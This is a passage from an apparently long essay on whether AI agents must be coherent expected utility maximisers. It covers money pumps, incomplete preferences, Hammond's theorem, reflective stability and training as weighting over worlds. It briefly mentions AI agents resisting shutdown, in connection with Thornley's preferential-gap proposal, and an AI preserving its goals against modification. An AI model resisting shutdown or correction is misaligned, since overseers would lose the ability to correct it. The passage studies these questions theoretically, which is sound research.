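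5. The agent therefore prefers A to both B and C, which contradicts step 1.

Thornley says that the proof extends easily to larger decisions. The proof does need the second assumption. Suppose an agent gives up A for B, then unexpectedly loses B and has to choose between A− and something worse still. Both are worse than A, so the policy forbids both options. Thornley answers that this loss is due to the agent's ignorance and doesn't reveal a defect in its preferences. An expected utility maximiser that doesn't know about later offers can also end up with less than it could have had.

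The policy makes an agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that started with B may swap it for A−, but an agent that gave up A to get B may not. Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open should guide a choice would rule this out. That assumption may be right about rationality, but it is weak evidence about machines, since a developer can build an agent that remembers what it has turned down. Thornley points out that the agent also has good reason to follow the policy, because it protects the agent from every money pump for completeness without requiring it to act against its preferences.

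Gustafsson takes completeness for granted when he argues for the other three axioms, so those money pumps don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

### Wentworth and Lorell's contracts

Wentworth once held a view close to Thornley's, arguing that a group of utility maximisers, each with a veto, could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a group would gain by signing a contract that completes its preferences.

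In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and their utilities differ.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two people share a pizza and are sometimes offered a swap for one with a random topping. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Suppose that, under this rule, the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give anchovy the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal.

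John vetoes every swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes every swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can't trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The contract removes these two vetoes. The pair then behave as if they ranked sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

For example, suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The table gives the chance, out of 64, that they end up with each topping.

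| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.16 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John gives up his, and David gives up his with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

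John would lose if only he gave up his veto. If both gave theirs up, both would gain, but David would gain very little, and he could lose if pepperoni were offered more often. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use a random draw when the contract is signed to decide whether David gives up his veto (last row). The probability of two thirds keeps the chance of anchovy at 9 in 64, so the contract only turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni pizzas, a change both of them want.

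The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. The agent can add the missing preferences at random, using probabilities that keep the third option as likely as before. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences of this kind are unstable, because an agent that can bind itself has a reason to complete them. Once the agent has completed them, any remaining lack of preference works like a tie, so a utility function can represent its preferences. This function ranks only definite outcomes, so the argument would need further steps to reach expected utility.

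### Does the veto rule create the loss?

Thornley objects that the argument assumes a short-sighted way of choosing. John and David think about the future when they sign the contract, but when an offer comes they consider only whether they like the new pizza more than the one they have. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this "inconsistent myopia", but reply that it may be realistic if a designer or a training process shapes a short-sighted system's preferences in advance.

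Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, points out that the veto rule assumes the agent looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent with a gap between two options doesn't have to choose this way, because it can take either one.

Suppose instead that the pair compares whole plans for dealing with the three offers, and prefers one plan to another whenever both members do. The pair will then reject the plan of vetoing as they go, because removing both vetoes gives each member a higher average. They get this benefit without a contract, but the plan they follow may be exactly the one the contract would have imposed, so Wentworth and Lorell could still be right about how such an agent would behave.

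### Petersen's theorems

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if neither forcing nor non-forcing money pumps can make it worse off. He proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that is enough to make an agent invulnerable. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still open and acceptable to it, and picks one that no other plan in this set beat at an earlier point. The comparison at earlier points only decides between plans that the agent ranks equally or does not rank against each other, so the agent never has to choose against its preferences.

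In Chang's money pump, the agent can plan at node 1 to keep A, end with B, or end with A−. It prefers A to A−, so only the first two plans are acceptable. If it goes on to node 2, A is no longer available, and the agent has no preference between B and A−. But ending with A− was worse than keeping A at node 1, so the agent keeps B.

Petersen's theorems don't require transitivity. They require only that the agent's preferences contain no loop in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers one of them. When there is no uncertainty, this is enough to protect even a short-sighted agent from forcing money pumps. For protection from non-forcing ones, he considers three ways of planning:

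- An agent may make a fresh plan at each step. With his rule it never follows a dominated plan, provided that the odds of an event don't depend on what it intends to do afterwards.
- An agent may reason backwards from its later choices. His rule then works without that restriction, although a simpler rule that ignores earlier comparisons can fail.
- An agent may choose a plan at the start and stick to it. It is then safe by construction, because it never carries out a plan that was worse than another when it chose.

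The theorems hold for decisions of any size, including decisions under uncertainty, as long as the agent has a correct model of the decision it faces. The result therefore doesn't depend on small examples, which Wentworth suspected were misleading because they assume that many other trades never happen. The agent has no utility function but avoids dominated strategies whatever it is offered, which directly contradicts the first premise of the coherence argument.

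### Trammelling

Petersen also considers the worry that such an agent will come to act as if its preferences were complete. He calls this trammelling. In one of his examples, an agent chooses first between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both prizes it picks. It prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and has a gap between any version of A and any version of B. If each choice is considered separately, the agent may pick either option. But an agent that takes A and then B could have had B+ and A+, which is clearly better. Petersen's rule excludes that combination and permits the other three.

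Each of the three pairs of choices also fits some complete ranking. An agent that takes B+ and B may rank both versions of B above both versions of A, and one that takes A and A+ may do the opposite. So if you saw only these two choices, you could always describe the agent as a utility maximiser.

Petersen thinks this is harmless. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Both plans were acceptable at the start, and the agent's choice of one doesn't change that.

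Wentworth replied that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan at time zero and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. If you care about what the agent does, it doesn't help that it could have picked another plan. Wentworth was thinking of Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to stop agents from resisting shutdown, where behaviour after the choice matters a great deal.

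I think Petersen has the better case on the coherence argument. Suppose the agent picks B from A, A+ and B, and in another situation picks A+ from A+, B and B+. The gaps in its preferences permit both choices. But an agent with complete preferences that picks B in the first situation must like B at least as much as A+. Since it prefers B+ to B, it must also prefer B+ to A+, so it can't pick A+ in the second. No single utility function fits both choices, although neither is dominated. Wentworth's point does limit what we can learn from a single plan, since we can't tell from one efficient policy whether the preferences behind it are complete.

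Trammelling can also happen when an agent discovers options it hadn't considered. Suppose it takes B over A, expecting no further choices, and then someone offers to swap B for A−. An extended version of Petersen's rule makes it refuse because it knows it could have had A, so it has to choose B over A− even though it has no preference between them. Petersen proves that this never happens if the discovery only reveals new routes to the same outcomes. If new outcomes appear, he can still limit how much trammelling occurs. When the outcomes fall into separate classes, with all outcomes comparable within a class and none comparable across classes, at least as many outcomes always remain open as there are classes.

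That limit holds only if, whenever you can compare one thing with a second and the second with a third, you can also compare the first with the third. Most everyday gaps in preference don't meet this condition. You may be unable to compare a Fabergé egg with your wedding album, but you can compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and you may well prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. The limit applies only to gaps that remain however much you improve one of the options. A designer could try to build such gaps into an agent, but we shouldn't expect ordinary gaps to have this protection.

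### Opaque sweetening

Replacing the two successive choices with a coin toss produces a problem that the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010. The agent has the same preferences as before and must choose between X and Y.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A | B |
| Y | B+ | A+ |

Whichever way the coin lands, the agent doesn't prefer Y's outcome to X's. Yet X gives an even chance of A or B, while Y gives an even chance of an improved A or an improved B.

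Hare's argument for Y uses a third option, which gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails. This option is better than X however the coin lands. It also offers the same prizes as Y with the same probabilities, so the agent should be indifferent between it and Y. The agent should therefore prefer Y to X. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), the philosopher Ralf Bader also defends comparing options by their overall chances of yielding each prize.

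Bales and colleagues hold that X is permissible. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an action if, in every possible world, its result is no worse than any alternative's, provided that the action doesn't affect which world is actual. Someone who chooses X knows that, however the coin lands, they won't prefer what Y would have given them, so it seems strange to forbid the choice.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always adopt the attitudes we would have with full information. If a coin toss decides which of two gambles will give you sugar, you know that you will prefer one gamble after the toss, but you should be indifferent before it. They also argue that Y does better on the considerations that make the outcomes worth having. Suppose A is a career as a lawyer, which pays more, B is a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling, and the sweetening is an extra dollar of salary.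 X and Y offer the same chances of fulfilment, and Y offers better chances of money, so nothing the agent cares about favours X overall.

Their main argument is a proof that the agent should not care which side of the coin gives A and which gives B. Suppose A is an apple, B is an orange, and a third outcome, poison, is worse than both in every way. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't mind which side of a fair coin gives the apple and which gives the poison, and likewise for the orange and the poison. Neither of these comparisons involves a gap. The next step uses four gambles on three equally likely states.

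| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble is the same as the one before, except that the poison in one state has been swapped with the fruit in another. Since states with the same outcome shouldn't affect a choice, the agent is indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so by transitivity between G1 and G4. G1 and G4 both give poison in state 3, so that state can be ignored. They differ only in that the apple and the orange have swapped places. The agent is therefore indifferent between X and the reverse of X, which gives B on heads and A on tails. Y is better than the reverse of X on both heads and tails, so the agent must prefer Y to X.

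The proof relies on a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, so an agent that rejects that principle can still choose X. X is not dominated, because Y isn't better in either world. But the agent could still end up with a dominated outcome if it faced a second choice on the same toss, with heads and tails reversed. Choosing X both times yields A and B however the coin lands, while choosing Y both times yields A+ and B+. An agent that plans for both choices together will see that choosing Y twice is better than choosing X twice.

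### Marbles and matchsticks

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) gives a new argument against permitting incomplete preferences. In its example, Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She is also risk-neutral. But her preferences are incomplete, because she has no preference about trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles.

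Suppose that in one gamble she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, so on average she gains nothing. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, so on average she gains one marble. She should prefer the second gamble. But she doesn't prefer its result to the first gamble's result on either heads or tails, so the principle that permits X also permits her to choose the first. Each gamble involves only one kind of item, and Lederman thinks a principle that gives the wrong answer here has a serious problem.

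He then raises a harder problem, which remains even if Y is required. Mira is offered a coin toss. On heads she trades two marbles for four matchsticks, and on tails she trades two matchsticks for four marbles. She doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has. On average the toss gains her one marble and one matchstick, but Lederman finds it bizarre that she should want a gamble when she doesn't want any of its prizes. The principle that she shouldn't is called Negative Dominance. It allows preferring Y to X, because one of Y's prizes, A+, is better than one of X's prizes, A.

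Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, given how Mira values each item on its own:

1. Take a four-sided die that gives her four matchsticks, takes four matchsticks, gives her four marbles or takes four marbles. She should be indifferent between rolling it and keeping what she has.
2. Improve the die by adding four marbles when she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks when she loses marbles. She should now prefer to roll it.
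3. Two sides of the improved die give her four marbles, and either cost her four matchsticks or leave her matchsticks alone. She should treat them as a sure gain of four marbles for two matchsticks. By the same reasoning, the other two sides amount to four matchsticks for two marbles.
4. The improved die is therefore as good as the coin toss, so she should prefer the toss to keeping what she has.

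*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) develops an alternative theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job that offers a choice between a fixed package of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays as Mira values her collection should prefer the fixed package, even if they can't rank it against either of the gamble's outcomes. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) also treats rejecting Negative Dominance as the most natural response for people who accept gaps, although it means giving up the view that X is permissible. Lederman is not fully satisfied with either response and takes seriously the possibility that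 rational preferences have to be complete.

Even if he is right about rationality, Mira doesn't give up a sure gain by refusing one bet on the toss. She would if she also refused a second bet on the same toss with heads and tails reversed, since accepting both would gain her two marbles and two matchsticks however the coin landed. To avoid this, she only needs to consider the two bets together, because Negative Dominance doesn't stop her from accepting a sure gain that she prefers to what she has.

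## Do requirements of consistency over time lead to expected utility maximisation?

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid losses by remembering what it has turned down. An older argument for expected utility rules this out, because it requires an agent to treat every choice as if it were the first. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that an agent that meets this requirement, along with a few others, must maximise expected utility. His theorem concerns how an agent's choices at different times fit together, and doesn't involve trades or losses.

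### Hammond's theorem

Hammond's agent faces decision trees. A tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice, a chance event with known odds occurs, or the agent learns something about which possible world is actual. Every path through the tree ends in a consequence. The agent follows a rule that marks at least one option as acceptable at each choice point. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain-language summary of the theorem, which an AI model wrote and Hammond approved. The first three conditions are as follows:

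- The menu condition: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both. Hammond calls this consequentialism.
- The subtree condition: at any choice point, the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- The rule covers every finite tree that anyone could build from the consequences.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) motivates the approach with an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 thinks of ordering it with a radio, which would bring the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. The consequences are the same whether he decides on the radio with the car or afterwards, so buying the radio would be a mistake by his own standards.

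Let X ≽ Y mean that X is acceptable when the agent chooses between X and Y. This relation is complete, because the rule always makes at least one option acceptable. It is also transitive. Suppose that A ≽ B and B ≽ C, and that the agent can choose any of the three.

1. Let the agent choose between taking A and going on to a choice between B and C. If C is acceptable from the full menu, going on must be acceptable. B is acceptable in a new choice between B and C, so by the subtree condition it is acceptable here too. So if C is acceptable from the full menu, B is as well.
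2. By the same reasoning, if B is acceptable from the full menu, so is A.
3. At least one of the three is acceptable, so A is.
4. Now let the agent choose between taking B and going on to a choice between A and C. By the menu condition, it may go on and take A. By the subtree condition, A is then acceptable in a new choice between A and C, which means that A ≽ C.

A single decision tree is enough to derive Independence. With probability p, a chance event leads to a choice between X and Y, and otherwise the agent gets Z. The subtree condition requires the agent to choose between X and Y as it would if the chance event had never been part of the problem. At the start, the agent has two plans, which yield the lotteries pX + (1−p)Z and pY + (1−p)Z. The menu condition requires it to choose between the plans as it would between those lotteries. So it prefers the first lottery to the second exactly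 when it prefers X to Y.

These conditions still don't guarantee a utility function. Hammond's counterexample has three consequences, say a holiday, an ordinary day and death. The agent prefers the lottery with the lower chance of death, and considers the chance of a holiday only if the chances of death are equal. A utility function would have to rank the holiday above the ordinary day, and some small enough risk of death would then be worth taking for a near-certain holiday, but this agent never takes such a risk. Representing its preferences requires two utility functions, one for survival and another for holidays that only breaks ties. A fourth condition, continuity, excludes agents like this, and any agent that meets all four conditions maximises expected utility.

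The theorem can also supply probabilities for possible worlds whose odds are unknown. Hammond assumes here that the agent ranks consequences in the same way in every world, and that at least three consequences differ in value to the agent. The resulting probabilities are all positive, so the agent's prior is non-dogmatic. He has to exclude zero probabilities because of the subtree condition. If independence held when p was zero, the two mixtures above would both be Z, and the agent would have to be indifferent between X and Y whatever they were. Hammond later handled such cases with infinitesimal probabilities in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, and arrived at a form of expected utility with tie-breaking.

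### What the theorem implies about preferential gaps

In a comment on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour can be represented as satisfying completeness, not that the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options. Grilo agreed. If the rule accepts both options, Hammond counts them as equally good, but an agent that couldn't compare them and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way.

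This is right about a single pair of options, but the theorem excludes preferential gaps once a third option is involved. Suppose an agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It accepts either option from A and B, and either from B and A−. If it met all the conditions, the transitivity proof would require it to accept A− when it could have A. It doesn't accept A− in that case, so it must break one of the conditions. An agent that refuses A− after giving up A breaks the subtree condition, because it would accept A− instead of B if it had never had A.

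Hammond's theorem therefore counts against such an agent only if something is wrong with breaking the subtree condition. In this case, breaking it protects the agent from a loss. The same question arises for agents whose preferences are complete but violate independence.

### Three ways to plan with Allais preferences

Yudkowsky's money pump for the Allais preferences can be set out as a decision tree. The agent holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, it can pay $1 to swap this for a ticket that gives a 90% chance of $5 million on heads. If the coin lands heads, it can pay another $1 to swap back.

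| Plan | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first ticket | $1 million | Nothing |
| Swap, and keep the gamble | 90% chance of $5 million, minus $1 | Minus $1 |
| Swap, and swap back after heads | $1 million, minus $2 | Minus $1 |

Before the toss, the agent likes the second plan best. After heads, it would rather have the sure million.

A naive agent picks the plan that looks best at the moment, without considering whether it will carry that plan out. It swaps before the toss and swaps back after heads, so it ends up following the third plan, which is worse than the first however the coin lands.

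A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them. It knows that it would swap back after heads, so it can choose only between the first plan and the third. It keeps the first ticket and pays nothing. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post that defends violations of independence, describes sophisticated agents as immune to money pumps. But suppose someone also offers this agent, for $2, a gamble ticket that it can't swap back. If it likes the gamble enough before the toss, it will buy the ticket, because it predicts that it wouldn't stick to the second plan. It then has a 90% chance of $5 million on heads and is $2 poorer. The second plan would have given it the same chance for $1, so its strategy is dominated.

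The philosopher Edward McClennen described a third kind of agent, the resolute agent, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. It evaluates whole plans at the start, picks the best and carries it out without reconsidering. Here it pays $1 and keeps the gamble after heads, although it would take the sure million if it faced the same two options for the first time. Its plan is not dominated, because no other plan in the tree does at least as well in every case and better in some. A resolute agent will avoid dominated plans in other trees too, as long as it knows the whole tree and never ranks a dominated plan above the plan that dominates it.

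The naive and sophisticated agents both break Hammond's menu condition, because they don't end up with what they would pick from the full menu of plans. The resolute agent meets that condition but breaks the subtree condition. *On The Independence Axiom* makes essentially this point, though it calls the subtree condition "consequentialism". Hammond derives independence from the two conditions together, and an agent can drop one of them without becoming exploitable.

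Someone who accepts the subtree condition will ask why a resolute agent should care, after heads, about a branch that it can no longer reach. *On The Independence Axiom* compares the agent's behaviour to keeping a commitment that has become burdensome but was worth making. It also defends the Allais preferences themselves, on the grounds that giving up a guaranteed million for a gamble may matter more than slightly raising an already high chance of getting nothing. People can reasonably disagree about this as an account of rationality. But the risk of exploitation gives little reason to predict that machines will satisfy the subtree condition, because an agent that sticks to its plans is at least as safe from exploitation as one that reconsiders.

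The post's other example of a resolute agent, one that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, is less convincing. This agent behaves as if its utility were the logarithm of wealth when bets multiply its wealth, and as if its utility were wealth itself when bets add to its wealth. The post counts this dependence on the type of bet as a violation of independence. A reader replied that an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth has a fixed utility function, and so satisfies independence. Such an agent carries out its plans, as any expected utility maximiser does.

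### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (April 2026) presents a theorem that starts from a different kind of consistency over time, namely whether an agent would hand over to another agent that behaves as it does. The aim was an argument that doesn't assume an optimiser from the start. By contrast, the complete class theorem begins with scores, and money pump arguments assume that the agent would rather have money than go round in circles.

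In the theorem, a scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each available action, over a fixed and finite set of outcomes. An agent is a consequentialist if its choice, which may be random, depends only on this list. The definition allows strange behaviour. An agent that always takes the first action qualifies, and so does one that gives each outcome a number and picks the action whose expected value is closest to 12.

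The second definition concerns a leader who is about to retire and must pick a successor from a list of candidates. The leader knows only the probability of each scenario the successor might face, so each candidate amounts to a lottery over outcomes, and the leader's choice between them is itself a scenario. A candidate is like-minded if it would produce the same lottery over outcomes as the leader in every scenario that might come up. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever there is a like-minded candidate, the leader's choice leads to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

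The agent that aims for 12 fails this test. Suppose its successor will face one of two equally likely scenarios, each offering a choice between 10 and 15. The agent would take 10 in either one, since 10 is closer to 12. But a candidate that takes 10 in one scenario and 15 in the other averages 12.5, which is closer still, so the agent appoints that candidate over one that shares its own preferences.

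The central step of the proof generalises this. Suppose a leader takes the apple when choosing between an apple and an orange, in that order (scenario 1), but takes the orange when the order is reversed (scenario 2). In scenario 3, every action yields an apple. The table shows two situations in which the leader has to choose between two candidates. In each situation, two scenarios are possible and equally likely.

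| What the successor may face | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 or 2 | Like-minded: takes the apple in 1 and the orange in 2 | Takes the apple in both |
| Scenario 1 or 3 | Takes the orange in 1 and gets an apple in 3 | Like-minded: takes the apple in 1 and gets an apple in 3 |
| Resulting lottery, in both situations | Even chance of an apple or an orange | An apple for certain |

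To be stable, the leader must appoint the first candidate in one situation and the second in the other. But the leader faces the same lotteries in both situations, so a consequentialist must choose the same way in both. Therefore, no stable consequentialist can have this leader's pattern of choices.

A direction is a way of shifting probability between outcomes. It is free in a scenario if the agent could have shifted its result that way. The leader above could have shifted from apple to orange in scenario 1 and from orange to apple in scenario 2. The proof shows that if a direction is free for a stable consequentialist in one scenario, the opposite direction is not free for it in any other.

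This excludes the Allais preferences. An agent with these preferences takes a sure $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, so it turns down a shift of all the probability from $1 million, with 90 percentage points going to $5 million and 10 to nothing. It also takes a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million, so it turns down a shift of 50 points to $1 million, with 45 coming from $5 million and 5 from nothing. The second shift is the reverse of the first, at half the size. The difference in size doesn't matter, because the agent could have made half of the first shift by randomising evenly between the two options.

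The rest of the proof is much like that of the complete class theorem. A hyperplane separates the free directions from their opposites, and its normal vector gives each outcome a utility. If some free directions lie within the hyperplane, the agent has made choices that this utility doesn't explain. The proof then repeats the step inside the hyperplane to find a second utility, and so on. With four possible outcomes, the result is an ordered list of three utilities. The agent maximises the first in expectation, using the second to break ties and the third to break any that remain. Conversely, if a like-minded candidate does best in every scenario by this ordering, it also does best on average.

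The author calls this behaviour expected utility maximisation, but an agent that puts avoiding death before everything else also behaves this way, and its preferences violate continuity. Hammond's first three conditions also allow such an agent, so the two theorems reach nearly the same conclusion.

They differ over indifference, which the 2026 theorem doesn't allow. The leader in the table might be exactly indifferent between apples and oranges and take whichever comes first. It would then be an ordinary expected utility maximiser, yet it would count as unstable under the theorem. This instability leaves it no worse off, since it doesn't mind which fruit its successor gets. An agent that picks arbitrarily across a preferential gap may fail the stability test for the same reason, so failing isn't a sign that an agent's preferences are defective.

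### Memory and untried situations

The proof works because a consequentialist sees only a list of lotteries. The author calls this an "information bottleneck" that makes the two situations in the table look the same to the leader. An agent that could also see who the candidates were and what they might face could appoint the like-minded candidate both times.

The definition therefore excludes any agent whose choice depends on more than the lotteries now available, including resolute agents and agents that remember what they turned down. Yet a resolute leader is stable in an ordinary sense. After swapping its ticket, it would want a successor that keeps the gamble after heads, because this is the plan. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be those that violate independence, citing work on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the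 policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. This doesn't contradict the 2026 theorem, because these agents aren't consequentialists by its definition.

The theorem also requires stability in every possible succession, including ones that nobody will ever arrange. A leader that appoints like-minded successors in every case it meets may still fail this requirement because of a case it never meets. Within each succession, the probability of each scenario must also be the same whoever takes over. This excludes cases in which a successor's reputation affects these probabilities, such as when a country faces fewer attacks because its new leader is known to retaliate.

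Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* argues in the opposite direction, from having a utility function to having stable preferences. An AI that wants paperclips won't turn itself into one that doesn't, because it expects that this would lead to fewer paperclips. The article adds that less advanced systems may not understand which changes to themselves would preserve their preferences, so a system with a utility function could still fail to pass it on. The 2026 theorem, by contrast, concerns leaders that know exactly what each candidate will do.

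### What counts as an outcome

Both theorems need a list of outcomes that covers everything the agent cares about. Treating "A− after giving up A" as a different outcome from "A−" might reconcile the menu condition with an agent that remembers what it gave up. But Hammond's third condition would then require trees in which the agent receives "A− after giving up A" without ever having had A.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a general version of this problem in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*. He asks whether arguments from sequences of choices can support expected utility as a rule for every agent, whatever it values. If an agent cares about fairness or integrity, a full description of an outcome may reveal which choices led to it, in which case the same outcome can't occur at several points in a decision tree. Many of the lotteries used in von Neumann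 and Morgenstern's axioms may also make no sense. An agent without preferences over these lotteries violates the axioms, but it needn't make any bad choices as a result.

Schwarz suggests repairing the argument by starting with an agent that cares only about money, for which the trees and lotteries do make sense, and using the usual arguments to show that it should maximise expected utility. If a single rule connects beliefs, desires and choices for all agents, it must agree with expected utility maximisation in this case, and expected utility maximisation is plausibly the simplest rule that does. He leaves many details open. The last step infers the simplest general rule of rational choice, which would be a weak basis for predicting what a particular machine will do.

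A commenter on the 2026 theorem made a similar objection, using the example of someone who wants to climb a mountain for its own sake. If the outcome includes the climb, the theorem requires an impossible scenario in which climbing leads to not having climbed. If the outcome leaves out the climb, the person isn't a consequentialist. The author replied that the climb is better seen as an outcome and the signals sent to the muscles as the actions, because most sequences of movements that someone could make in front of a mountain end with them on the ground. The commenter answered that a dancer may value moving their legs for its own sake too. The author had already granted that the theorem doesn't hold for an agent that cares about its actions as such.

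The restriction to finitely many outcomes has a similar effect. Reality is continuous, so someone has to sort possible histories into a finite number of groups, and the theorem applies only relative to that sorting. The author also accepts that the theorem can't be applied to infinite ethics, since the proof works only in finitely many dimensions.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* acknowledges a gap between its theorem and real agents. People choose their own successors no more often than they encounter money pumps, so stability can't explain why they behave as they do. The author hopes that a similar argument applies to thinking, because choosing a plan to keep in mind is a little like choosing who you will be when the next observation arrives. But the author also gives reasons to doubt this. People don't survey the whole tree before they choose a thought,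 and they can have preferences about the thoughts themselves. Thinking also improves their predictions, so the odds of the next observation depend on the thought they chose. Finally, they have to work out for themselves which lotteries are available.

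## Must a trained agent be Pareto efficient over possible worlds?

Developers train a machine-learning system by choosing a score, running the system in many situations, and adjusting it to raise its average score, rather than by making it satisfy axioms. If this process works well enough, it might produce expected utility maximisers whether or not money-pump arguments succeed, because a system with the highest possible average score is already maximising an expectation.

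### Training as a weighting over worlds

Take a delivery robot that earns a score for each trip, and suppose that the state of the road is the only thing outside its control. In training, the road is dry on 90% of trips, wet on 9.9% and icy on 0.1%. Training adjusts the robot's policy π to raise

J(π) = Σ w(θ) S(θ, π)

where S(θ, π) is the average score on road θ and w(θ) is that road's share of the training trips. The shares are non-negative and sum to one, so they have the form of a prior. A policy with the highest possible J is Bayes-optimal for that prior.

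Training starts with weights on the roads, whereas the complete class theorem starts with an efficient policy and finds a prior to fit it. If every road has a positive weight, the weights form a non-dogmatic prior, so an exactly optimal policy is Pareto efficient among the available policies, even if the robot can't randomise.

The weights matter only where the robot can't tell which world it is in. If it can see ice, it can drive one way on ice and another on tarmac, and an exactly optimal policy does as well as possible on both, whatever the weights. But if ice looks just like a wet road, the robot has to drive at the same speed on both. Wet trips are 99 times as common as icy ones, so driving faster raises its average score as long as it loses fewer than 99 points on ice for each point it gains on wet roads.

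These weights needn't match anyone's beliefs. A developer who wants a cautious robot might train it on far more ice than it will encounter, and the robot would then be Bayes-optimal for a prior that nobody holds.

### Optimisation and competition

Arbital's article on optimised agents argues for coherence without relying on exact optima, which are rare. It argues that strong and general optimisation will tend to remove any behaviour that is dominated by an alternative that is easy to find and needs few resources. Someone who keeps paying for taxi rides in a circle can see the waste without a theorem about transitivity. Programmers who watch their system do the same thing will want to fix it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm will strengthen whatever behaviour earns more reward.

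Perfect coherence would take too much computation, and the article doesn't predict it. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement A is, and then how likely it is that A and B are both true, where B is a lemma that makes A easy to prove. The agent may give a higher probability the second time, although A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. The article does predict that people won't be able to name a large inconsistency in advance. If they could work it out, so could the agent, and if it were harmful enough for them to care about, it would be worth removing.

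Competition adds to this pressure. Grace (2021) lists it as one of three routes to coherence, along with an agent's reasons to reform itself and its makers' reasons to reform it. Rivals also make rare weaknesses matter, because a bad trade that would come up once in a million times by chance will come up every day once somebody has learned to profit from it. Agents that keep losing like this run out of resources, and developers replace them. Harris, in a summary of Bales's paper on exploitation, calls it natural to assume that a competitive environment will force AI systems to avoid exploitable preferences, given enough data and computing power.

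This is a good reason to expect advanced agents to avoid blatant waste, but a weaker reason to expect Pareto efficiency, which rules out every dominated policy, including those whose better alternatives are hard to find or matter only in strange situations. Arbital acknowledges that optimisation might produce a very capable agent without removing some particular kind of inconsistency. It adds that a system might remain predictably incoherent if it owes its power to running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware and can't improve itself. The article therefore advises developers against safety plans that depend on an agent being coherent.

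### When training stops short of the optimum

How inefficient can a well-trained policy be? Suppose the average score of π is within ε of the best available policy's, and another available policy π′ dominates π.

1. The average score of π′ can't be higher than the best, so it exceeds that of π by at most ε: Σ w(θ) [S(θ, π′) − S(θ, π)] ≤ ε.
2. No term in this sum is negative, because π′ does at least as well as π in every world.
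3. No single term can therefore be larger than ε. If π′ gains Δ in some world with weight w, then w × Δ ≤ ε, and so Δ ≤ ε / w.

For the robot, with ε = 0.01, this gives the following limits.

| Road | Weight in training | Most that a dominating policy could gain there |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| Wet | 0.099 | 0.101 |
| Icy | 0.001 | 10 |

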